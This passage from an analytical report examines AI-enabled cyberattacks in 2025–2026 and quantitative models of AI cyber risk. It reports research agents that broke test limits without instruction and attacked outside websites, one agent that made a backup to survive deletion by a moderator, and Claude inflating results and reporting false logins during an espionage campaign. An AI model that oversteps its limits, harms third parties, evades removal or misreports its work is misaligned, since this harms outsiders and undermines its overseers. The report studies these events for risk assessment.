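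The total is likely to rise, because after a month of searching OpenAI expected to find more cases and send more notices, some about events from months earlier. Sabin reports that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone beyond the limits of their tests. These are possible breaches of test rules, and many may have affected nobody outside the companies. The researchers saw similar activity as late as 16 September and have not established who ran every agent.

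### Which of METR's steps the incidents test

The incidents are evidence about the second step of METR's sequence and say very little about the others.

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| A model spreads beyond its developer's control | None from OpenAI's cases, since the agents came from its own research environment |
| Agents go rogue | Partial: they broke limits without instruction, but while working on tasks that people had set |
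| Agents earn money and obtain computing power | None of OpenAI's five categories covers this |
| The population hides and resists shutdown | Very weak: agents preserved shared notes |
| A large population does serious harm | None |

An agent that attacks a website to answer a question about school counsellors has not gone rogue in METR's full sense, because its developer started it, pays for its computing power and can switch it off. The incidents do show that an agent can attack outsiders without seeking independence and without anyone intending the attack, which was mostly a prediction before 2026.

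There is also some evidence that the agents coordinated, as a rogue population would need to. Independent researchers told Fortune about more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. When a moderator of a German programming wiki began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. This preserved some notes a little longer, but the agents themselves still depended on OpenAI's computers. Much of the activity that Cable and colleagues traced collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity, as one would expect if somebody had stopped the agents at their source.

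METR's scenario starts with a model that has left its developer's control, so it doesn't cover these incidents, in which agents attacked outsiders from inside the developer's own systems months before anyone there noticed. For this kind of harm, the number of agents a company runs and how closely it watches them matter more than whether any of them can replicate. The incidents don't weaken METR's reason for caution about its scenario, because nothing in them suggests that rogue agents could outcompete criminals for money or computing power.

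## Google's report of a fully automated attack, November 2026

The companies whose agents attacked websites in 2026 had not intended the attacks. Over the same period, deliberate attackers were handing more of their work to AI. Anthropic described an early case in November 2025, and a year later Google reported attacks that it believed were the first of their kind to run without a person.

### Anthropic's espionage case of 2025

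In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack other organisations. It closed the accounts involved and published its findings that November, attributing the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a few.

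Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that the attackers delegated tasks including looking for vulnerabilities, collecting credentials and exploring compromised systems.

The percentage counts operations, so it doesn't measure how much of the difficult work was automated. An ordinary scanning tool also carries out nearly every operation in an attack, even though a person chose the target and wrote the exploit. Claude's part was unusual because the work depended on what it found in each system.

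Claude also reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem when most of their model's reports of flaws turned out to be wrong.

Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could check, and that complaint still stands. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now, because scores on CVE-Bench rose steeply between early 2025 and February 2026.

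The case is weak evidence about mass exploitation, because a well-resourced group chose its 30 targets with care and stayed involved throughout.

### What Google found on an exposed server

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a system, which its researchers call exploit_agent, that turned newly published patches into attacks with no person involved. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* points out that working out a flaw from its patch has traditionally needed a skilled researcher.

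Attacks have run without a person before, but Slammer could use only the one exploit its author had given it. If Google is right, exploit_agent could keep adding exploits for as long as software makers kept releasing patches.

Google's researchers found the system on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The server also held victims' stolen data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells (back doors on web servers). One script erased rival attackers' webshells, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Attackers often encounter rivals in mass exploitation, as in the Japanese React2Shell case.

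The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One comment, in a settings file, was an instruction to enter the keys for AI services there and not in a chat. This suggests that somebody built the system for another person to use, or that an AI coding tool wrote the file and included the instruction for its own user. If an AI tool wrote it, the comments would be slightly weaker evidence about the builder, though a model normally answers in the language its user writes in. Google did not name a group or a state.

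The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Lazzaroni notes that Google neither named the organisations nor confirmed that the attackers had compromised all of them. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google also didn't disclose how many attacks succeeded. Nobody outside Google can estimate the harm without the number of victims or the success rate.

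Finding stolen data on the same server as exploit_agent doesn't prove that exploit_agent stole it, because the password-guessing scripts could have got into some of the sites it came from. Google may well have logs that connect exploit_agent to the stolen data, but Otto, Matthews and Lazzaroni don't describe any.

Google is more confident in its forecast than in the details of this case. Otto quotes its judgement that attackers are "highly likely" to keep using such systems against organisations worldwide, because the systems are easy to adopt, extend with new exploits and run at scale. That forecast would be reasonable even if exploit_agent had compromised only a few French websites.

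### How much of the attack ran without a person

Otto writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but Google's own wording is narrower. According to the passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, attackers used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two parts of an attack. After getting in, an intruder still has to find something worth taking and, in most cases, turn it into money.

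Two other details support the narrower reading. Google rates AI threats in stages, and Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the threat has reached Stage 5, in which AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also expects simple attacks that need little or no human help to appear within three months, and complex ones within six, according to InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another outlet's report. Google would have little reason to forecast the simple attacks if it thought AI had already carried out whole attacks with so little human help.

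Most likely, exploit_agent found and exploited flaws by itself, while a person set it up, decided roughly what to attack and used the access it gained. That would still be a real change from the FortiGate attack, where the attacker could not repair failed exploits.

The shift to full autonomy would also be fast. SecurityBrief Asia, covering earlier research by Google, described the move towards autonomy as incremental and reported that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to exploit zero-days. The November finding doesn't contradict the observation about zero-days, because exploit_agent worked from patches and therefore attacked known vulnerabilities, not zero-days.

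Google had reported an AI-made zero-day exploit once before, in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group said that criminals had planned to use it for mass exploitation, and that Google's discovery of the flaw might have stopped them. The exploit's code included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. But people had planned that operation, and the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid login.

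### The PHP flaws and the exploits that did not work

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, together called PHP2Shell, showed unusually clearly what happens when a great many people try to produce an exploit at once. Both let a stranger run commands on a web server and had a severity score of 9.2. Wiz put the share of the internet affected at 70%, which presumably means websites that use PHP, not all machines online. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October, after details had leaked before the planned announcement.

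One of the flaws had gone unfixed since an audit in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's account in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the developers could not agree on a repair because each option risked breaking other software, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made both flaws urgent. On the day the patches came out, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Many operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026).

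Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Fake exploits had circulated for React2Shell too.

Bad exploits also make attacks harder to count. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. Amazon recorded one on 17 October but could not tell whether it would work against real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). watchTowr saw attempts on the day of the patches but, Alspach notes, did not establish how many organisations had been compromised. Sensors count useless attempts too, which may partly explain why news outlets disagreed about whether mass attacks on PHP had begun.

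The flood of broken exploits costs attackers some time, though probably not much. Suppose that 300 are in circulation, three of them work, and an attacker tests them in random order at ten minutes each:

expected number of tests = (300 + 1) / (3 + 1) ≈ 75

That is about 12.5 hours of work. If owners patch as fast as they patched React2Shell, the delay lowers the number of vulnerable machines by 5%. The work may deter an amateur who doesn't know how to test an exploit, and an agent could help that person just by doing the sorting.

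The broken exploits are good evidence that people can now produce plausible-looking attack code without understanding it. They are weaker evidence about exploit_agent, because an agent can run its exploit, see it fail and try again, whereas someone who posts a chatbot's exploit doesn't need to find out whether it works. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a way to check its results when it worked on the Firefox fixes. According to Matthews, Google says that some exploits made by autonomous tools failed, but that would be true whether the success rate was 10% or 90%.

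### Why agents leave so many traces

An agent works by trial and error, and many of its attempts fail. Each failed login or refused request can leave a record in the victim's logs. A careful human intruder might spend an hour reading before typing one command, but an agent that loses nothing when an attempt fails has no reason to be as cautious.

In late October, Mandiant described attackers using ARTEX, a system of several AI agents, inside a victim's Amazon cloud account. According to Lazzaroni, ARTEX generated 27 events in 23 seconds as it tested different permissions. In one campaign, the attackers got deep into a network within 15 minutes.

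These systems also rely heavily on standard tools, which defenders have had years to learn to recognise. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that autonomous agents also used standard tools and left distinct traces in campaigns tracked by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

An attack that generates many suspicious requests is easier to catch only if the defenders monitor for them. The Japanese organisation in the React2Shell case had plenty of such requests in its logs but learned of the break-in only from a user. Small sites like this are natural targets for mass exploitation, so attackers may lose very little by being noisy. Against a hardened target, the same noise could get the attack stopped in its first minute if something reacts in time. A team that reads its alerts the next morning would be far too late to stop an intruder who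 needs 15 minutes.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, concludes that defenders will need AI agents of their own. Google sells such a product, and simpler automation would be enough for some of the defence. For example, a fixed rule can suspend an account after a burst of refused requests without using a language model. The rule would sometimes lock out a legitimate but misconfigured program, which is one reason many organisations prefer to have a person decide.

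Published cases also probably make AI-run attacks look clumsier than they are, because noisy, careless attackers are easier to detect. Researchers found exploit_agent, like the FortiGate attacker's files, on a server that someone had left open.

### CyberStrikeAI and two attacks led by people

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, examined three more exposed servers, which attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes cases that varied widely in automation. In the most automated case, the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a free security-testing tool that had already been used in attacks on FortiGate firewalls. TrendAI found no evidence linking any two of the cases to the same person.

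| Case | Part played by AI | Period in 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI | 44 agents ran most of the attack process | A short period in October | At least 19 organisations "subjected to validation activity" |
| Attack led by a person with AI help | Planning and writing tools | 24 days in August and September | Land and business records, Windows credentials and emails stolen from one server |
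| Experienced operator | Writing tools and scripts only | At least six campaigns, January to October | Opportunistic attacks on network devices and servers; no total given |

"Validation activity" seems to mean checking whether suspected weaknesses were real, which is different from breaking in. The platform produced a report in a standard format for each of the 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News reports no theft from any of them. The one theft it describes in detail comes from the case that a person led, and the server involved still had its default password.

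Three cases are far too few to show that human-led attacks do better. The attacker with 44 agents was active only briefly, and may have been interrupted or still preparing. The comparison still shows why the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. The only confirmed loss began with a default password, and changing it would have blocked that way in.

TrendAI's researchers think AI has given attackers a larger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Hultquist similarly told reporters that attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Google also found other free tools of this type in use. Matthews reports that one, CAIRN, appeared in intrusions against organisations including some in the American aerospace sector. Attackers already had plenty of scripts for scanning, but Matthews reports that they used a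 tool based on another free tool, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

### What a scanner with a fresh exploit could have done

Once a working exploit is public, a conventional scanner can do most of what exploit_agent did, as the scripted attacks through React2Shell showed. For that flaw, an agent that wrote its own exploit would have reached at most 13% more machines.

A scanner cannot use a flaw that has no published exploit. Most known vulnerabilities have none, and a system like exploit_agent could matter most for these. An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that software makers release 20 patches, each for a flaw on 1,000 exposed machines, and that an attacker who strikes immediately compromises 2% of them. Suppose also that owners patch at the same rate as they did for React2Shell, and that working exploits are published for five of the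 flaws after 30 hours and never for the other 15.

| | Scanner with public exploits | System that writes its own exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it can use | 5 | 20 |
| Victims per flaw | about 18 | 20 |
| Total victims | 88 | 400 |

The uplift is 312 victims. Speed accounts for only 12 of them, and the other 300 come from the 15 flaws that the scanner could not use. The uplift would drop to about 125 if only 40% of the system's exploits worked and the attacker used public exploits for the rest. That 40% is a little below Mythos Preview's success rate on the Firefox fixes.

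So it would be most useful to know which flaws exploit_agent used against the French websites, and whether public exploits for them existed at the time. If they did, a scanner could have reached nearly all the same victims. Lazzaroni mentions that Google found analyses of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites. These are a lead, but they don't prove that the system found a flaw it could exploit. Add-ons are a plausible place to look for uplift, because there are so many that human attackers have never bothered with most of them.

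The cost of running the models would normally limit this. Each Windows exploit cost about $2,000 to produce with Mythos Preview, and few add-ons have enough users for an attacker to recover that much, though flaws in websites are usually much cheaper to exploit. But attackers can avoid this cost by using stolen access to AI services, and Google reports a growing trade in it. Matthews writes that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total in the worst cases. At $2,000 each, $100,000 would pay for 50 exploits, and an attacker using a stolen account wouldn't have to recover any of that money.

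Such a system also can't start work on a flaw until a patch appears, and some attackers exploit flaws before then. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and nobody has established how many of those flaws attackers found with AI. If the rise continues, though, a growing share of victims will be attacked before either exploit_agent or a scanner with a public exploit could have started.

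## Numerical risk models and AI developers' danger thresholds

Public records of AI-assisted attacks omit much of the information needed to estimate harm, such as exploit_agent's success rate, so estimates have to rely partly on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, was one of the first systematic attempts to produce such estimates. It estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, first without useful AI and then with it. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of numerical estimates. These are levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards.

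### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a type of target and a method. Murray and colleagues rank the attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. OC1, the lowest level, is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 is a gang of about ten professionals with about $1 million, and OC5 is the top unit of a leading state. The scenarios range from an OC1 fraudster redirecting invoices to an OC5 unit spying on a weapons maker.

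AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected it to help.

None of the nine scenarios pairs a low-skilled attacker with a known vulnerability. The amateurs use phishing, and the OC2 groups buy stolen passwords or send malicious emails. The closest scenario has an OC3 gang attacking small firms through known flaws in their public-facing software, and it is the only one with a full set of published numbers. Its attackers are skilled, but they don't need original exploits. Ghost, one of the real gangs the scenario is based on, used publicly available exploit code against outdated software in more than 70 countries.

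### One scenario in numbers

The gang breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. It rents the ransomware from a larger criminal group, which makes it an "affiliate" of that group. The estimate is a product, like the first estimate of harm for mass exploitation, but it starts from the attackers instead of the exposed machines:

annual damage = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

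Murray and colleagues derive the number of gangs from a chain of assumptions. They start with 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide and assume that 200 of them are gangs of this size. They estimate that 40% of these gangs target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten.

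The number of attempts depends mainly on labour. An average attempt takes about five person-days, because half fail after a day and a quarter take ten days. With six people attacking full time, the gang could manage six attempts a week, which the researchers halve to allow for poor coordination, giving about 150 a year. Two other methods give 350 and 400, and the researchers settle on 200.

To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assume that the gang must succeed at every stage. They estimate the damage as $650,000 for recovery plus an expected ransom of $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay and the estimated average payment is $550,000.

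The table shows the most likely value of each input. The second column of figures is for the best AI of late 2025, and the third is for an AI that can solve every task in two security tests.

| | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the gang's code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
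| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Success at every stage | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
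| Annual damage | $104m | $258m | $590m |

Murray and colleagues give the first total as $102 million because they round the damage per attack to $0.8 million. The other two totals come from the same multiplication with unrounded inputs. They are only a rough guide, since the researchers warn that multiplying the most likely values is statistically unsound, and their own simulation gives different results.

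The product of nine fairly high probabilities is low, so a gang that is more likely than not to get in still fails about 15 times out of 16. Small improvements at several stages also compound. In the middle column, no stage improves by more than 11 percentage points, but the overall chance of success rises by 70%.

The baseline implies that each gang carries out about 13 successful attacks a year (6.4% of 200). Records of the LockBit and RansomHub operations suggest only three to six per affiliate. Nobody has counted attacks per gang, but some affiliates are individuals, so a gang of ten could well carry out more.

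### Which input matters most

Murray and colleagues also give a low and a high value for each input, at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Changing one input at a time in the version without AI gives these results:

| Input changed | Range | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 to 40 | $10m to $417m |
| Attempts per gang | 75 to 500 | $39m to $260m |
| Damage per success | $0.35m to $1.9m | $45m to $243m |
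| Running the gang's code | 20% to 90% | $42m to $188m |
| Getting in | 25% to 90% | $43m to $156m |

The number of gangs affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 40. No test of an AI model can measure that number.

In this scenario, the chance of success contributes most to the uplift. It rises by a factor of 2.2 between the first and last columns of the earlier table, while the number of gangs rises by a factor of 1.8, the number of attempts by 1.25 and the damage by 1.16. Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase, though the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

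That last finding may be out of date. In the estimates for late 2025, the 95th percentile is 588 attempts per gang per year. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in 39 days, though most of the break-ins were shallow, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But if AI can do much of the work that limits a gang to three attempts a week, an increase from 200 to 250 looks too small.

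The scenario also leaves out the number of exposed machines. An attempt begins once a gang has found a vulnerable firm, and Murray and colleagues assume that such firms are plentiful, which is reasonable when ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year among tens of millions of small firms. On these assumptions, halving the number of vulnerable firms would hardly reduce the damage, because the gangs are limited by their working hours and would attack the other half. The same patching would halve the damage from mass exploitation by scripts, which is limited by the number of vulnerable machines. If an AI agent greatly reduced the work each attempt takes, gangs would be limited more by the number of vulnerable firms, so patching would matter more.

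### From test scores to a range of damage

No one can look up how much an AI model improves a gang's chance of breaking in, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate it from the hardest task the model could solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real flaws that companies paid outsiders to report. For each input to the risk model, experts assumed that AI could solve a given task and everything easier, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again.

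A scenario with ten inputs and five tasks for each required 50 estimates per expert. Nine human experts made these estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, and for the AI columns in the table above, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists.

The human experts and the language model mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human estimates of the increase in total damage were higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The table may therefore understate what the human experts expected.

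The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The researchers turned each estimate into a probability distribution. In each of 100,000 runs, the computer picked one simulated expert, drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplied them. Mixing experts within a run would separate a pessimist's guesses, so high and low guesses would partly cancel out and the range would look too narrow.

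For the AI of late 2025, the most common result was about $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that solves both tests, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline comes from simple multiplication, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution.

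Lopsided distributions also explain a strange result. In the espionage scenario and in one about ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model thought that AI tools could mislead attackers, which is plausible, but it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

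With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. This lowers the estimated damage by about a quarter without any suggestion that attackers will do worse.

Even the top of the simulated range leaves out rare disasters. The experts estimated averages, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to account for extreme events when doing so. They suggest modelling such events separately. Weaver and Paxson's estimate for a worst-case worm is an example, though it gives a loss without a probability.

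The late 2025 column is out of date. It assumes a model that solved about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. Models have since improved so much on similar tests that the last column is probably closer to the situation at the end of 2026.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) present a Google DeepMind framework that measures where AI reduces the resources an attack requires, but does not estimate damage. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the effort needed for stages that used to take a long time or rare skill.

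They compare the method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The work has four stages:

1. Choose the basket. They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks, along with records of ordinary incidents, and picked seven types of attack.
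2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most in time, effort or knowledge. They used incident data from Mandiant and asked experts to compare the costs of stages in past attacks.
3. Build tests for those stages, in settings as realistic as possible.
4. Run the tests and combine the savings into a score for the model.

A hypothetical example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours, with two spent finding a target, eight writing an exploit and ten working inside the network. AI that cuts the exploit work to one hour saves 35% of the total time, and AI that halves the work inside the network saves 25%. But if a working exploit is already public and takes only an hour to adapt, the attack takes 13 hours without AI. AI can then save almost no time on the exploit, while halving the work inside the network saves 38%. For known vulnerabilities with public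 exploits, most of the time AI could save comes after the break-in, which is also where the FortiGate attacker probably gained most from AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect stages such as reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access. They gave 50 unpublished challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. The score is far out of date, but the conclusion fits most of the 2026 incidents.

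A cost saving matters most where it makes an unprofitable attack profitable, as in the earlier break-even example, so its size alone doesn't determine the harm. To estimate damage from DeepMind's score, an analyst would also need to estimate how many attackers would respond. SaferAI had to get those estimates from experts.

### The developers' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to write threat scenarios much like SaferAI's and to identify the stages where AI would help an attacker most. The companies' formal commitments are less detailed.

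OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

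The High threshold could cover an agent that breaks into thousands of neglected servers, because it refers to scale. This reading is debatable, since the first of the threshold's two examples requires targets with reasonable defences and the second includes finding the flaws. The Critical threshold applies only to hardened targets.

In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One reason was that its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. OpenAI has since rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical for a newer model, which is weaker than finding that the model had reached that level.

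Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, described the threat from mass exploitation more directly, with a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. By September 2025 the company had replaced this with a level for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The newer definition doesn't mention how well the targets are defended. Many small break-ins might add up to severe harm, but it is doubtful that any single one would count as a high-impact attack.

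In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a new type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The version of Anthropic's policy that applied until February 2026 had no formal threshold for cyber attacks and listed them only as an area for further study. Anthropic has since reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around published risk reports and external review. Its most visible precaution against cyber attacks was restricting the release of one model, Mythos Preview.

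Thresholds based on attacks against hardened targets give poor warning of mass exploitation, because attacks like the FortiGate campaign and exploit_agent's may do great damage with models well below Critical. The thresholds also give no protection against open-weight models from developers that haven't set any, and the laboratory worms ran on such models.

Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds more generally, because a company that doesn't measure risk can't show how far its safeguards reduce it. They want regulators to be able to set limits on expected damage instead. A limit in dollars would count losses whether they were spread across a thousand small victims or fell on one large one. But if the limit were $500 million a year and the estimate ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a regulator couldn't tell whether the risk was over the limit. Murray and colleagues also advise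 against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Do test scores predict harm?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that harm depends on whether attackers adopt a model and what they gain from it, as well as on what the model can do. They applied this approach to models used as assistants for security tasks. The models complied with most requests and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because attackers would gain little advantage.

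SaferAI's modellers agree with much of this. They cite the paper as a reason for their work, and Swanda is one of their co-authors. In response, they include attackers, targets and damage in the estimate and use test scores only as evidence about some of the inputs.

This answers the objection in principle, but the link between score and input is sometimes very weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to estimate how AI would affect the size of ransoms, reasoning that better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. They concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either test. Some of their experts pointed out that a model trained heavily on technical problems may be no better at negotiating. The link is more convincing for breaking into systems, since BountyBench tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws.

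The expert estimates also have weaknesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. One estimated an input at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, which is a danger in a field where one incident can stay in the news for weeks.

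Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement, and that published numbers let critics show exactly where they disagree. The nuclear comparison is the weaker point, because nuclear engineers can combine their judgement with long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and so learn something new from a detailed model of the plant. No such record exists for gangs using AI, so the estimates from a risk model can't be much better than the guesses behind them. Controlled experiments comparing attackers with and without AI would help, but Murray and colleagues note that these are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to existing AI models.

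Data on cybercrime damage are poor even for attacks that don't involve AI. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that earlier estimates of the worldwide total differed by several orders of magnitude, and tries to narrow the range. SaferAI's scenario uses an average ransom of $550,000, derived from a survey figure of $106,000. The modellers assumed this figure was a median and multiplied it by about five, the approximate ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. The scenario's recovery cost comes from a survey that seems to have asked each firm about its most serious attack, which would make the figure too high for a typical attack.

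They checked their figures against an outside total. Scaled up to all ransomware affiliates, the scenario implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, reasonably close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis counted for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the scenario, and the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up the rest.

Murray and colleagues also assume that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. They justify the first assumption by noting that people have easily bypassed safeguards, and suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that criminals get access as safeguards improve. They justify the second by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions raise the estimate, possibly by a lot. For example, if AI-assisted monitoring halved the gang's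 chance of reaching other machines, the total damage would also halve.

That benefit may reach only a few defenders soon. GovAI leaves the net effect of AI defences to future research, and says the effect on organisations with few resources is particularly uncertain. An average over all defenders would hide the problem, because a mass attacker can skip firms with good monitoring and still have plenty of others to try.
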